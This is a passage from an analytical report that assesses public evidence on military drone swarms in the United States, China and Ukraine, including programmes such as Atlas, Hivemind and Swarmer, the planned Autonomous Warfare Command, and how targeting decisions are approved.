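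Shield AI planned to begin flight tests in July 2026 and hold an operational demonstration in the autumn, in which one operator would direct a group of LUCAS drones. Neither the company nor the Pentagon said in advance how many drones would take part. By early December, neither appeared to have announced that the demonstration had taken place. It may still happen before winter, or it may have happened in secret, since the Pentagon's research office had already left Breaking Defense's questions about the timetable unanswered in May.

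*LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories* (Altman, 2026) reported on 9 November that the robotics company Machina had won a $9 million contract to prove that it can build LUCAS drones with robots at remote locations. As with the CCAs, the Pentagon is investing in the aircraft while the software meant to make them work as a group is still unproven. Much less is at stake with LUCAS, because it is a working weapon even without Hivemind.

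### Drone boats off Taiwan

The swarm software Hivemind directed drone boats in a public, staged exercise off Pingtung, in southern Taiwan, according to TechRadar's *Hivemind AI takes command of drone boats* (August 2026). The boats were SeaShark 600s and 800s from the Taiwanese manufacturer Thunder Tiger. Hivemind found the search area by itself and planned the boats' routes as they went, using radar, cameras and the tracking signals that ships broadcast. When it spotted an object worth investigating, it organised the boats around the object, and together they guided another ship safely out of the area.

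The boats appear to have responded to events and divided a job among themselves, as a swarm should. But the account comes from the two companies and doesn't include the number of boats, how often people intervened or whether anyone jammed the signals. There may have been only one boat of each of the two models, and GAO's minimum for a swarm is three vehicles.

Coordination is also easier to test at sea, because a boat can slow down or stop while its software computes its next move, whereas a LUCAS has to keep flying. In this commercial trial, the boats' mission was to search an area and escort a ship, and it did not involve weapons. For American programmes, the trial is evidence that Hivemind can coordinate vehicles other than aircraft. The companies plan to hold trials in the open ocean next. Neither company has yet announced an order from the American or Taiwanese armed forces for the boats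 as a swarm.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Replicator drone programme had no permanent home in the armed forces until Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. The command would have "service-like authorities" over autonomous and robotic systems (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The US Army, Navy and other services recruit, train and equip troops, and combatant commands lead them in operations. Special Operations Command is the usual exception because it can also develop and buy its own equipment. Hegseth's phrase suggests a similar arrangement for drones, in which the people who use them would also help decide what to buy.

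Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, counts the new command as the military's twelfth combatant command. Hegseth had earlier spoken of a sub-unified command, which would have answered to an existing combatant command. Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported in October that each service will also set up its own component.

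The Autonomous Warfare Command does not yet exist, although some headlines say that the United States has "created" it. Hegseth's target date is 1 October 2027, and he needs legislation from Congress first. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing for the command under Owen West, the director of DIU, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. It will test a system in which front-line units, engineers and companies modify equipment together, with more of the money and decisions close to the units. The services are also creating job categories and career paths for drone specialists. These may matter as much as the headquarters, because units lose the skill when a swarm operator moves to an unrelated post after two years.

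Hegseth has some support in Congress. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee published a summary of its defence policy bill, which would permit a "Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command". Committee staff told DefenseScoop that a four-star general would lead it, with special powers over testing and limited powers to buy drones from online marketplaces. They said the command would bring the work together at first and later hand the job of building drone units back to the services.

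The case for a central command rests on Replicator's experience. Its office could buy drones but not train anyone to use them, so it had to rely on services that had not asked for them. Mixed fleets also need common standards, which separate services are unlikely to agree on by themselves. Marks made a related argument to the Senate about Russia's Rubicon unit, which combines buying, training and developing new tactics in one organisation.

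Replicator's problems are also an argument against the command. One industry source told The Washington Times that DIU struggled because the Pentagon had set it up alongside institutions with their own rules and never integrated it well. A twelfth command could repeat that on a larger scale, with the services guarding their own budgets and drones. Infantry, ships and aircraft also need different swarms, and a central buyer may understand those needs less well than each service does. Placing a component of the command in every service could reduce this risk, or it could help the services resist the command. Much depends on whether Congress gives the command its own money, because Replicator never had a budget line and relied on repeated requests to shift funds from elsewhere.

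The name is already causing confusion. In April 2026 General Donovan, who had moved from DAWG to lead US Southern Command, set up his own Autonomous Warfare Command, according to U.S. Southern Command's *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). That regional command covers Latin America and the Caribbean, and its existence doesn't show whether the national command is on schedule.

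*Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the national command's purpose as advancing operational drones and robots across all the services. The command has no forces yet, and its start-up money is supposed to come from the reconciliation bill, as *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported in October. If Coons is right that Congress has run out of time for that bill, Hegseth will have to find the money in the ordinary budget or persuade the next Congress to provide it, less than a year before the command is due to open.

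## China's drone swarms

Chinese state television has broadcast a system called Atlas launching drones, picking out a target and hitting it, but China publishes no contract, price or delivery date for it. The American swarm programmes, by contrast, have public budgets and orders but little footage of drones working together. Atlas's maker has also spoken frankly about what Chinese swarms cannot yet do, which is a better guide to their maturity than the broadcast.

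### Three vehicles and 48 drones

Atlas comes from China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defence electronics group, and uses three vehicles. The Swarm-2 carries and launches the drones, a command vehicle directs them, and a support vehicle presumably brings spares and equipment. CETC first showed the Swarm-2 at the Zhuhai air show in November 2024.

On 25 March 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV aired what it described as the first demonstration of the full process. According to *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026), CCTV's English script and shot list for the film, testers put three similar-looking targets in a strike zone at a test range. Atlas scouted the zone and identified which one was a command vehicle. The Swarm-2 then launched its drones, which locked on to the vehicle in flight and struck it.

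One Swarm-2 launcher holds 48 fixed-wing drones and releases one every three seconds, so that each has room to climb away. Emptying it takes 141 seconds. According to CCTV, a single operator can control up to 96 drones, or two full launchers.

The three-second gap between launches prevents collisions but spreads the drones out. CCTV calls them "high-speed" but gives no figure. At an assumed 150 kilometres per hour, the first drone would be almost six kilometres away when the last one left. A commander who wanted all 48 to arrive together would have to make the early ones circle or take a longer route, which uses fuel and gives the defenders more time to notice them. Two launchers firing at once would launch 96 drones in the same 141 seconds.

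The drones can carry cameras, explosives or jamming equipment, and the crew can change the launch order to suit the mission. Scouts might go first, then jammers, then attackers. Army Recognition's *China’s New Atlas Drone Swarm System Demonstrates How Algorithm-Driven Warfare Becomes Operational* adds radio relays to the payloads and argues that several waves with different jobs make a defender process more information in less time and use expensive missiles on cheap aircraft. This is true of any well-coordinated swarm, but the article relies on Chinese state media for its facts, so it does not show that Atlas is well coordinated.

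As CCTV describes it, Atlas would qualify as a swarm. The drones exchange information and adjust their positions to keep formation and avoid one another in rough air. CCTV does not say whether a drone takes over the work of one that is shot down.

### What 79 seconds of film can prove

At one drone every three seconds, a Swarm-2 could release at most 27 drones during the 79-second film, so the film cannot be an unbroken record of a full launch. The shot list includes drones leaving the vehicle, drones in flight, screens displaying a swarm, and a closing animation. CCTV's claim that nearly 100 drones can quickly get into a dense formation may be true, but viewers cannot confirm it by counting drones in the film.

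The film is good evidence that the Swarm-2 is a working launcher, not a mock-up, and that at least one drone hit a target its makers had chosen. Zhang Wei, an engineer who provides the commentary, watches the drone's camera feed and says "Let's see if it can hit it", which sounds like a real attempt with an uncertain result. But CCTV would probably not have broadcast a miss, and nobody outside the programme knows how many attempts came before this one.

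Using three similar targets was a sensible way to test recognition, but random choice would pick the command vehicle one time in three, so a single success is weak evidence. Five correct choices in a row would be much stronger evidence, because random choice would produce that only once in 243 tries. Engineers could also have trained the software on pictures of those same three vehicles. CCTV does not mention any moving or hidden targets, or any attempt to jam the drones.

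It is also unclear which system found the command vehicle. In CCTV's script, Atlas identifies it before the launcher opens, but Zhang credits "our drone swarm", which suggests that scouts were already in the air. If the drones searched the zone with their own cameras, the film shows the hardest part of the job. If the crew loaded the location before launch, it shows a guided strike on a known position, which many weapons can do.

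The evidence for 96 drones per operator has a similar gap. Army Recognition, citing the newspaper Global Times, gives 96 as the capacity of one command vehicle, which may hold several people. The film shows an operator at work but not how many drones that person was directing, or how many others were preparing launchers and watching screens. The operators in the OFFSET experiments relied on a sizeable support crew.

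Zhang calls the attack "autonomous" but does not say whether a person approved the target. If someone approved that specific vehicle, Atlas was semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's definition, no matter how much the software did.

SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* rightly treats the numbers as claims by a state broadcaster. Atlas has probably reached the second rung of the maturity ladder, where drones coordinate under one person's direction, and has reached the third if CCTV's account of the strike is accurate. No public evidence shows that it has reached the fourth, a production contract, although CETC may well have orders that China has not announced.

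### One soldier and 200 drones

Two months before the Atlas film, state media claimed that one soldier could direct about 200 drones. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, cautioned that "controlling" a swarm from one screen means setting objectives and monitoring progress while algorithms handle routes, spacing and the division of tasks. It judged that the demonstration almost certainly took place in a controlled setting with coordinates mapped beforehand.

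The 200-drone claim probably comes from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. If so, it is a research result from a military laboratory, and CETC's lower figure of 96 is the better guide to what a unit might receive, because it is for a vehicle that a manufacturer is promoting.

One person controlling 200 drones is believable but less impressive than it sounds. An operator who can manage 11 groups at once (a fan-out of 11) could direct 200 drones in groups of about 18. If all 200 fly as one formation, the operator manages only one group, and the ratio is almost no guide to the operator's skill or workload.

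The ratio also depends entirely on the automation. DroneXL points out that nobody could take over 200 flight paths if the automation failed mid-mission. A more useful claim would include how many separate tasks the soldier was running, the size of the support crew and the share of drones that finished the mission.

### The maker's own test

CETC's Intelligent Technology Research Institute made much the same complaint in an article published on 6 September 2026. According to Liang (2026), *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*, the institute argued that the sight of "hundreds of drones flying together" easily impresses people, but that looking impressive is different from being effective in combat. It proposed judging swarms by five abilities and gave its own view of China's progress in each.

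| Ability | What CETC says China can do | What CETC says is unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Survivability | Swarms of one type of drone reorganise after losses, broken links or jamming | Keeping mixed air, land and sea groups working when an enemy denies them communications |
| Situational awareness | Drones pool what they detect to sort targets, see through camouflage and fix positions | Finding small targets against a cluttered background |
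| Planning and decision-making | Large fixed-wing groups change formation, plan routes and share out tasks | Inventing tactics against an opponent who reacts |
| Mission execution | Launch quickly, scout, strike and assess the damage | Combining air, ground and sea drones, and working with other services |
| Learning and evolution | Improve through trial and error and practice against simulated opponents | Learning without human help while in operation |

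The Atlas film provides very little evidence by these standards. It shows one strike, which is part of mission execution, and one instance of recognition, which is part of situational awareness. It provides no evidence on learning, and none on survivability because, as far as CCTV's account goes, nobody shot at or jammed the drones.

CETC's admissions about what its products cannot do deserve more trust than its boasts, because a manufacturer gains little from them beyond a case for research money. The institute asks for more of that money to go to coordination, mixed swarms and resistance to jamming, all areas in which it works. The request for jamming research is also hard to reconcile with the claim that Chinese swarms already recover from electromagnetic interference. Perhaps they recover from mild interference on a test range but not from heavy jamming in war.

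CCTV advertises Atlas as using drones of different sizes that complement one another, while the institute says that mixed swarms will become viable only gradually, after breakthroughs in algorithms and long-range networking. Both could be right if Atlas uses a few closely related airframes with different payloads and the institute means more ambitious swarms, such as aircraft that work with boats and ground robots. The Pentagon wants that more ambitious capability from its Orchestrator software, so neither country appears to have achieved it.

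The institute complains that the Chinese industry has grown too quickly, with duplicated projects and more attention to hype than to results. It wants common standards, so that equipment from different makers can work together, and more frequent testing in realistic drills. The call for more such testing implies that it does not consider existing tests realistic enough.

Liang also describes a civilian use outside a test range, in which Chinese meteorologists observed Typhoon Noul with drone swarms throughout its landfall in July 2026. Gusts caused losses among the small drones at the last OFFSET experiment. Drones that keep working near a typhoon are much sturdier than those, although the report does not state how many flew or how closely they coordinated.

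### A carrier, a factory and an underwater record

China has announced several other swarm projects, and most of them are less mature than Atlas.

The Jiutian is a large jet-powered drone that the aircraft maker AVIC displayed at Zhuhai in November 2024. State media reported its first flight in December 2025. AVIC has promoted a belly module that would release small drones in the air. The Jiutian could carry short-range drones hundreds of kilometres further than a truck can, which would matter in a war over the sea. But it weighs about 16 tonnes at take-off and is not especially fast or stealthy, so it would need to release its drones before it came within range of good air defences. The aircraft is still at an early stage of development, and its first flight does not show whether the swarm works. The Pentagon had already tried releasing small drones from aircraft in 2016, with its Perdix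 drones.

AVIC's Cloud Shadow-200 and Cloud Shadow-500 (CS-200 and CS-500) matter because they are meant to be built in large numbers. The two drones, shown at Zhuhai in December 2026, resemble the Shahed and carry 50 and about 100 kilograms respectively. AVIC executives told Global Times that they would use car-manufacturing methods, on production lines designed for 10,000 drones a year and able to reach at most 100,000, according to a Reuters report from the show carried by AsiaOne.

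Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in October 2025. At 10,000 drones a year, a full year's output would supply a campaign of that intensity for less than two months. At the maximum of 100,000 a year, the factories would make more than 8,000 a month and could sustain such a campaign indefinitely.

These figures describe production capacity, not actual output. AVIC's representatives at the show were not available for comment, and China's defence ministry did not immediately respond to Reuters. No announced order shows that the PLA wants 10,000 of the drones. The claimed capacity is believable because China's car factories already produce engines and bodies in much larger numbers. The state press also says that the drones can attack in autonomous swarms, but without evidence of that, a large salvo is better described as a mass launch than a swarm.

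A Chinese team set a world record in November 2026 with 116 underwater drones, according to *A Chinese Team Made A Big Splash With A Drone Swarm* (Hively, 2026), published on the technology site Engadget. Hively considers the performance much more than a gimmick. Coordination is harder underwater than in the air because seawater blocks most radio and satellite positioning signals, so drones have to communicate slowly by sound or over short distances by light. The record is a real technical achievement if the drones adjusted to one another, but less of one if each followed a pre-programmed route, as in a light show. A navy would care less about the number of drones than about how far they can travel and whether they can find a submarine.

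AVIC's smaller Yunying-25 drone, which takes off vertically and can travel in the back of a pickup truck, has also appeared in public displays. Ten of them flew a coordinated routine for CCTV's Spring Festival gala in February 2026, according to Janes, which also reports AVIC's claim that a crew can launch one within five minutes of opening its container. Such a performance can demonstrate the drones' reliability but shows little about their tactics.

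| System | Highest rung on public evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas | 2, or 3 if CCTV's account is accurate | An announced order, and a test against jamming or a moving target |
| Swarm of about 200 drones with one soldier | 2, as claimed | The conditions of the test and the size of the crew |
| Jiutian | 1, for the aircraft alone | A public release of coordinating drones |
| CS-200 and CS-500 | None established | A documented flight test, an order and proof of coordination |
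| 116 underwater drones | 2 at most | Evidence that the vehicles responded to one another |
| Yunying-25 group | 2 at most | A military task |

### What the PLA takes from Ukraine

According to *Quelles sont les leçons de la guerre en Ukraine* (Bloj, 2026), the PLA regards the war in Ukraine as only a "transitional phase" before armies use AI and drone swarms on a large scale. That view helps explain why Chinese companies promote swarms so heavily even though both sides in Ukraine still rely mostly on drones with individual pilots.

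*Learning Without Bleeding* (Lee and Bondar, 2026), a CSIS study, traces how Chinese analysts spot innovations in the war in Ukraine and how the PLA turns them into training, equipment and units. It draws on more than 90 Chinese sources from July 2022 to August 2026. Chinese experts typically described a new tactic within four months, but the PLA took at least a year to build it into doctrine and practice, according to a summary of the study by the Ukrainian outlet Militarnyi (*CSIS*, 2026). By then, a tactic that depends on a particular radio frequency or jammer could be out of date. The lag matters less for lessons that stay useful longer, such as the value of hiding headquarters.

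The PLA has mostly studied the war in Ukraine as a potential target of similar attacks. Its analysts paid most attention to Ukraine's naval drones and its strikes on Russian airbases, and the PLA practised countering a raid like Operation Spiderweb four and a half months after it happened. That was quick, but holding one exercise is much easier than changing how a whole army fights. In exercises, units have also used jamming equipment and first-person-view drones that receive the pilot's signal through a fibre-optic cable, so jamming cannot break the link. Swarms are also vulnerable to jamming, but the cables suit them badly because each one connects a single drone to a single operator, and a hundred cables in the same airspace could easily tangle.

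Reports on ordinary units' training cover single drones and defences against them much more than swarms. In an earlier televised drill, described in Chan's *How is China's military learning from the Ukraine war?*, a brigade of the 82nd Army Group used reconnaissance drones and radars against opponents armed with missiles. In November 2026, The Star's *How are Chinese infantry units training to survive drone-filled battlefields?* reported that brigades were experimenting with their own counter-drone measures, and that analysts feared duplicated effort would slow progress. Two months earlier, CETC had made the same complaint about manufacturers.

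Drones play a larger role in simulations than in these drills. *Autonomous Battlefield*, a 2025 analysis from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, describes simulated Taiwan Strait scenarios in which the PLA relies on drones through successive phases, ending with precision airdrops to support an amphibious landing. A simulation shows what planners would like drones to do, and its designers choose how well the drones perform.

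In July 2025 a team led by Bi Wenhao of Northwestern Polytechnical University proposed fitting drones with small side-mounted rocket boosters, so that they could swerve sharply in the last seconds before an interceptor hit. According to Asia Times, the team was responding to reports that Ukraine had stopped about 90% of Russian drones. If a defender stopped 90% of a full Swarm-2 load, about five of the 48 drones would get through. Cutting losses to 80% would double that to about ten, the same gain as adding a second launcher vehicle. The boosters would have to be cheap and light enough to be worth adding, and they would improve each drone individually, not the coordination between drones.

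None of this shows that an ordinary PLA unit has received a swarm for its own use. State television has introduced two named air force operators of the GJ-11 stealth drone, but an engineer from a research institute explains Atlas in the March film. That suggests the system was still with its developers, although CCTV may just have wanted an expert to explain it.

The Pentagon's annual reports on the PLA do not fill this gap. In mid-2025 The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, wrote that the latest edition at the time had found Beijing prioritising AI for all its autonomous vehicles. That finding concerns intentions and budgets. The December 2025 edition could not have assessed the 200-drone claim or the Atlas film because it came out before both.

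### Officers who have to ask first

Swarms are most useful against targets that appear and move, which require quick decisions. If a strike on an enemy missile launcher needs approval from four levels of command, and each takes three minutes, the launcher could be six kilometres away by the time the strike is approved, driving at 30 kilometres per hour. Faster drones would not help much, because the delay is in getting approval.

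PLA Daily, the armed forces' newspaper, has published at least four articles since 30 July 2026 that favour giving front-line commanders more freedom, according to DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026). The July article said that scattered units without current orders must decide for themselves how to carry out their superior's intent, an approach Western armies call mission command. In October Shi Jiading and Zhao Lin wrote that troops in recent conflicts had missed opportunities because they had to seek permission level by level. They also argued that large, fixed command posts are easy to find and destroy, and that a unit given authority in advance can fight on after losing its headquarters.

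In November two researchers at the Air Force Research Institute, Xu Changshuai and Feng Xiaoyu, cited Ukraine's Delta system as an example. Delta is software that shares targeting information with frontline units. Troops can strike a target in their assigned area without further approval if a superior has already delegated the authority. "Time has become a scarcer tactical resource than firepower," Xu and Feng wrote. A similar rule would suit a swarm because its operator could receive an area, a time limit and a list of permitted targets before launch.

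Shi and Zhao propose that a unit's authority widen automatically under sudden threat and narrow again afterwards, while larger operations stay under central control. This would be difficult to apply, because someone has to decide when a threat is sudden enough, and an officer who judges wrongly may face punishment later.

American analysts doubt that the Communist Party will let officers make their own decisions, according to DroneXL. A Party committee oversees major decisions in every PLA unit, and officers share command with political commissars, which Party leaders see as a strength because it secures their control. Jones and colleagues add that the PLA has purged many of its operational commanders, including members of the Central Military Commission, the body that runs the armed forces, and may be choosing their replacements for loyalty instead of ability. The purges give the remaining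 officers good reason to seek written permission before acting.

Inexperience may also make senior officers reluctant to delegate. *China's military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons* (Ma, 2026) reports, from the same CSIS study, that China last fought a major war nearly 50 years ago, against Vietnam, that it did relatively poorly, and that its training lacks the "smell of gunpowder". Commanders usually learn which subordinates to trust by watching them make decisions under pressure, and scripted exercises provide few chances for that.

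The articles are still useful evidence, because officers rarely argue in the army's own newspaper for a change that the leadership has forbidden them to discuss. They show that the PLA knows about the problem and that some of its researchers want to loosen control, but not that any unit has received the new authority. Evidence for that would be an exercise in which a junior officer sent a swarm against an unplanned target without calling headquarters, preferably one that foreign observers could watch.

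China's leadership could gain speed without trusting junior officers by letting software make more of the decisions. PLA Daily has long maintained that AI cannot replace commanders, but it may no longer be able to keep that promise, according to *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026). On 8 December 2026, the newspaper published *在拥抱智能中有效驾驭智能* (roughly "Mastering intelligence while embracing it"), which credits AI with making command more efficient and warns that the change carries its own risks.

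Slow approval would hurt Chinese swarms much less in the opening hours of a planned attack than later. Runways, radar stations and fuel depots on Taiwan do not move, so senior commanders could approve every target days in advance. The delay would matter more once the defenders had scattered their missile launchers and command vehicles, the kind of target that Atlas identified in televised footage.

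## Swarms and heavy drones in the war in Ukraine

There is no public record of an American or Chinese swarm fighting an enemy. Ukrainian units have flown groups of coordinating drones against Russian forces since about 2024, usually three to eight at a time. Russia has probably done the same with groups of six or seven. These groups are much smaller than the hundreds of drones that Russia can send in one night, and most drones in the war still have one pilot each.

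### Mass launches, homing and coordination

Only coordinated groups of drones are swarms, but news reports on this war also use the word for mass launches and automatic homing. With automatic homing, a drone steers itself over the last stretch of its flight, usually after a person has picked the target.

A synchronised attack can look like a swarm. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), an analysis on a Ukrainian military news site, notes that drones can arrive together without communicating if planners have timed their routes. Operation Spiderweb, which Ukraine spent 18 months preparing, depended on this kind of planning. The difference between the two becomes visible once defenders shoot a drone down.

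| Type of attack | Who coordinates it | What happens when one drone drops out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass launch | Planners, before take-off | The others keep to their own routes | Russian Geran salvos |
| Automatic homing | Nobody, because each drone acts alone | Nothing changes for the others | Russia's Molniya |
| Coordinated group | Software, during the flight | Another drone can take over its task | Ukrainian groups running Swarmer's software |

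Russia's Geran drones, its versions of the Iranian Shahed, belong in the first row. Russia builds thousands of such drones a month, according to Militarnyi, and mixes them with decoys such as the Gerbera. It also varies their routes and heights, so that defenders must track many targets at once and waste interceptors on aircraft without warheads. As of August 2026, Militarnyi knew of no public evidence that Gerans choose targets collectively, reassign them after losses or reorganise an attack in response to what they detect.

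Some decoys may serve as radio relays, which is the most suggestive sign of a change towards swarming, because a swarm needs a network and relays are one way to build it. But a relay could just as well let a person hundreds of kilometres away watch a Geran's camera and steer it, which would increase human control. Radar tracks of a group reassigning its targets after losing a few drones would be stronger evidence of swarming.

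A Geran can also become more autonomous without becoming part of a swarm. In 2025, Tom's Hardware relayed a Ukrainian officer's account of a variant, the MS001, that carries an Nvidia computer and identifies targets by itself. If the account is right, the MS001 combines mass launch with automatic homing. The newer jet-powered Geran-4 and Geran-5 are faster, which gives defenders less time to react but doesn't make the drones coordinate with each other.

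### Automatic homing at the front

Automatic homing is the most common use of AI in Russia's attack drones. It deals with the loss of the pilot's radio link, which often happens just before impact, when the drone is low and close to enemy jammers.

The best example is the Molniya, a propeller drone made of foam and plywood. Civilian engineers first built it in garages, and the state later paid for mass production. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, the operator finds a target through the camera and locks on to it. Software tracks the target from frame to frame as a moving patch that stands out from its background, and corrects the drone's course. The attack continues even if the drone loses its link to the operator.

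The software cannot tell a tank from a tractor, so the operator must identify the target before locking on. If the software switches to another object nearby after the link is lost, nobody can correct it. This simplicity keeps the Molniya cheap. A basic version reportedly cost about $300 at first, and one with better cameras and a satellite link costs about $5,000. The Lancet, a more refined Russian drone with similar capabilities, costs about $50,000. In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets.

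The Lancet has a comparable aid. One operator said in an interview that he can switch on a feature he called "Ira" in the final approach, and that it "takes over and does the job". CSIS traced the name to IRRA, image-analysis software that the Lancet's maker, ZALA Aero, sells for its civilian drones. But a successful strike doesn't prove that the software guided the drone. When ZALA credited Lancets with hitting fast Ukrainian naval drones, Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage thought a person had probably steered the Lancet until impact.

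Homing makes a drone more likely to hit, but someone still has to find and lock on to a target for each Molniya. Attacking ten vehicles therefore requires people to make ten locks.

Foreign software seems to have helped Ukraine's long-range drones mainly by improving their navigation and aiming. When jamming cuts off satellite positioning, a drone has to estimate its location from its own motion sensors, and the errors add up. If the estimate drifts by 1% of the distance flown, the drone is five kilometres off course after 500 kilometres. Software that compares the ground below with a stored map can remove that error, and software that recognises a fuel tank can aim the drone at it. Shield AI claims to have made one-way attack drones in Ukraine far more accurate, and to the extent that this is true, such improvements are probably the reason. Auterion, another foreign supplier of drone software,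 has shown a coordinated group of drones, but Militarnyi's photographs of it come from a test in Germany in December 2025.

### Swarmer's missions

The best-documented swarms in the war run software from Swarmer, a Ukrainian company that Serhii Kupriienko and Alex Fink founded in 2023. The software works on drones from different makers. TechUkraine's *How Ukraine is Using Autonomous Drone Swarms in Combat* (2025) cites a September 2025 Wall Street Journal report that one Ukrainian unit had used swarms more than a hundred times in the previous year. Analysts cited in Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* considered this the first known routine use of swarming in combat.

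A typical mission at that time used three drones, one for reconnaissance and two to drop small bombs. Kryzhanivska (2025) reports in *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, a newsletter on Ukrainian arms, that combat groups ranged from three to eight drones.

| Step | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Choose the area to search | The operator |
| Map a route to it | The reconnaissance drone's software |
| Approve a strike on a target | The operator |
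| Choose which bomber goes first, and when | The drones |
| Change the plan when a battery runs low | The drones |

Swarmer says that people approve strikes. The software coordinated the drones by deciding order and timing, but if the company's account is accurate, they were semi-autonomous in the Pentagon's sense. The headline of Cherevko (2025), *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*, could lead a reader to think that the drones chose whom to attack.

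The crew consisted of a navigator, a mission planner and a drone operator. Kupriienko told Defense One that the same work had previously taken nine people. A three-drone group still needs one person per drone. A group of eight has between two and three drones per person, and a group of 25 would have about eight. Most of the labour saving therefore depends on using groups larger than the typical one.

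Swarmer's mission counts are much larger than that one unit's record. The company's total was more than 70,000 by September 2025 and, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone swarm startup Swarmer raises $18 mn* (2025), more than 82,000 by the next month. *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports more than 100,000 missions from April 2024 to May 2026. If every mission had been a swarm and each unit had flown about a hundred a year, hundreds of units would have needed the software by 2025. The totals more likely include every mission that used Swarmer's software, including flights by single drones. The number of true swarm missions is unknown and probably far smaller.

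That would also explain why RUSI wrote in 2026 that nobody had used swarms on a meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. Another reason is that RUSI defines a swarm more strictly.

### Larger groups and the question of responsibility

By 2026 Swarmer was working on larger groups and smaller drones. Kupriienko said in the spring that the company had spent six or seven months preparing its software for operational use on first-person-view drones, starting with groups of ten or more. Its largest successful test in 2025 used 25 drones, and the software is designed to handle up to 690, split into groups with different jobs. In August, Militarnyi mentioned groups of three, eight and 25, and judged that the software was still used in combat only locally, far from directing hundreds of drones across a wide front.

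One obstacle is the amount of information the drones have to share. Kupriienko defines a swarm as a group in which every drone knows everything about all the others and can decide without a leader. A group of *n* drones has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that must stay up to date with each other, which means 3 pairs for three drones, 28 for eight, 300 for 25, and 237,705 for 690. Broadcasting to many drones at once greatly reduces the number of messages, but all the drones then compete for the same radio channel. Straight Arrow News reported that early Swarmer missions overloaded their networks. Dividing a large swarm into groups helps because a bomber does not need constant updates from a drone 20 kilometres away.

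Kupriienko says that an operator can step in when a single drone goes wrong, but not for every drone in a swarm. Engineers therefore have to plan for lost links, navigation errors and faulty bombs before take-off. Swarmer borrows its testing method from self-driving cars, trying to reduce the error rate and trace each error to its cause so that it does not happen again in combat.

Kupriienko assigns responsibility using the "kill box", a NATO term for an area in which forces may attack. An officer sends ten drones to find and strike any tanks or jammers in the area, and is responsible for whether civilians are inside, as an officer who ordered rocket fire would be. The comparison is fair on that point, but the drones would also have to identify the tanks, which a rocket battery doesn't do. An order to strike any tank in an area is also too broad for a semi-autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's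 definition. If Swarmer's ten drones attacked without further approval, they would be selecting the targets themselves, even if it was clear who had sent them.

### Cargo drones in groups

Coordinated flight may be spreading faster in supply work than in attacks. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (November 2026) described how the Da Vinci Wolves, an assault battalion, directs several cargo drones through one interface. The operator marks an area on a map, and the system works out routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator switches between them with a click and flies each one by hand only for the last few minutes.

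Drones that take off one after another also arrive one after another, so one operator can guide each in turn. If a delivery flight takes 20 minutes and the operator steers for the last three, each drone flies itself for 17 minutes. The fan-out formula from the OFFSET research then gives 17 ÷ 3 + 1, or about 6.7, so one person could handle six drones. If all six arrived at once, five would have to circle while the operator guided the first.

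The ministry says the battalion doubled its deliveries within a month, but it gives no starting figure and does not say whether the unit also received more drones in that month. The system is better described as one operator with several drones than as a swarm, because the ministry does not mention any drone taking over another's load. It is still good evidence that one person can usefully direct several drones near the front, in work where an error means losing a box of supplies rather than striking the wrong people.

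### The V2U

Russia's nearest equivalent to Swarmer's groups is the V2U, a propeller-driven attack drone with a warhead of about three kilograms. It first appeared at a military event in Kazan in September 2024 and entered combat in Ukraine's Sumy region in February 2025, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). By May 2025 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who has examined wrecked V2Us, estimated that Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day. If they all flew in groups of six, that would be five to eight groups a day across the entire front.

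Wrecked V2Us have yielded several clues to how the drone works.

| What specialists found | What it makes possible | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An Nvidia Jetson Orin computer on a Chinese circuit board | Recognising objects on board, without a link to the ground | How reliably it tells military vehicles from civilian ones |
| A good camera and a 128-gigabyte drive | Comparing the ground with stored pictures to find its way | How often it gets lost |
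| A laser that measures height above the ground | Checking its position by the rise and fall of the land | How well this works over flat fields |
| In mid-2025, a mobile-network modem with a Ukrainian SIM card | Letting a pilot steer by video | Whether a pilot did so on a given flight |
| In October and November 2025, no modem at all | Flying with no control signal for an enemy to jam | How the drones could exchange information |
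| Wings painted in different colours | Recognising one another by camera | Whether the software uses the colours |

Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, the HUR, published details of the Russian V2U drone's electronics in June 2025. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes the HUR's main finding, the drone's "ability to autonomously search for and select targets". The HUR also found only one GPS module, which is consistent with a drone designed to fly without satellite signals. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* cites two RUSI analysts, who explain that such a drone can navigate without these signals by matching rivers, roads and forests to its map. Where that fails at low altitude, it can compare the changing distance to the ground with the expected terrain contours.

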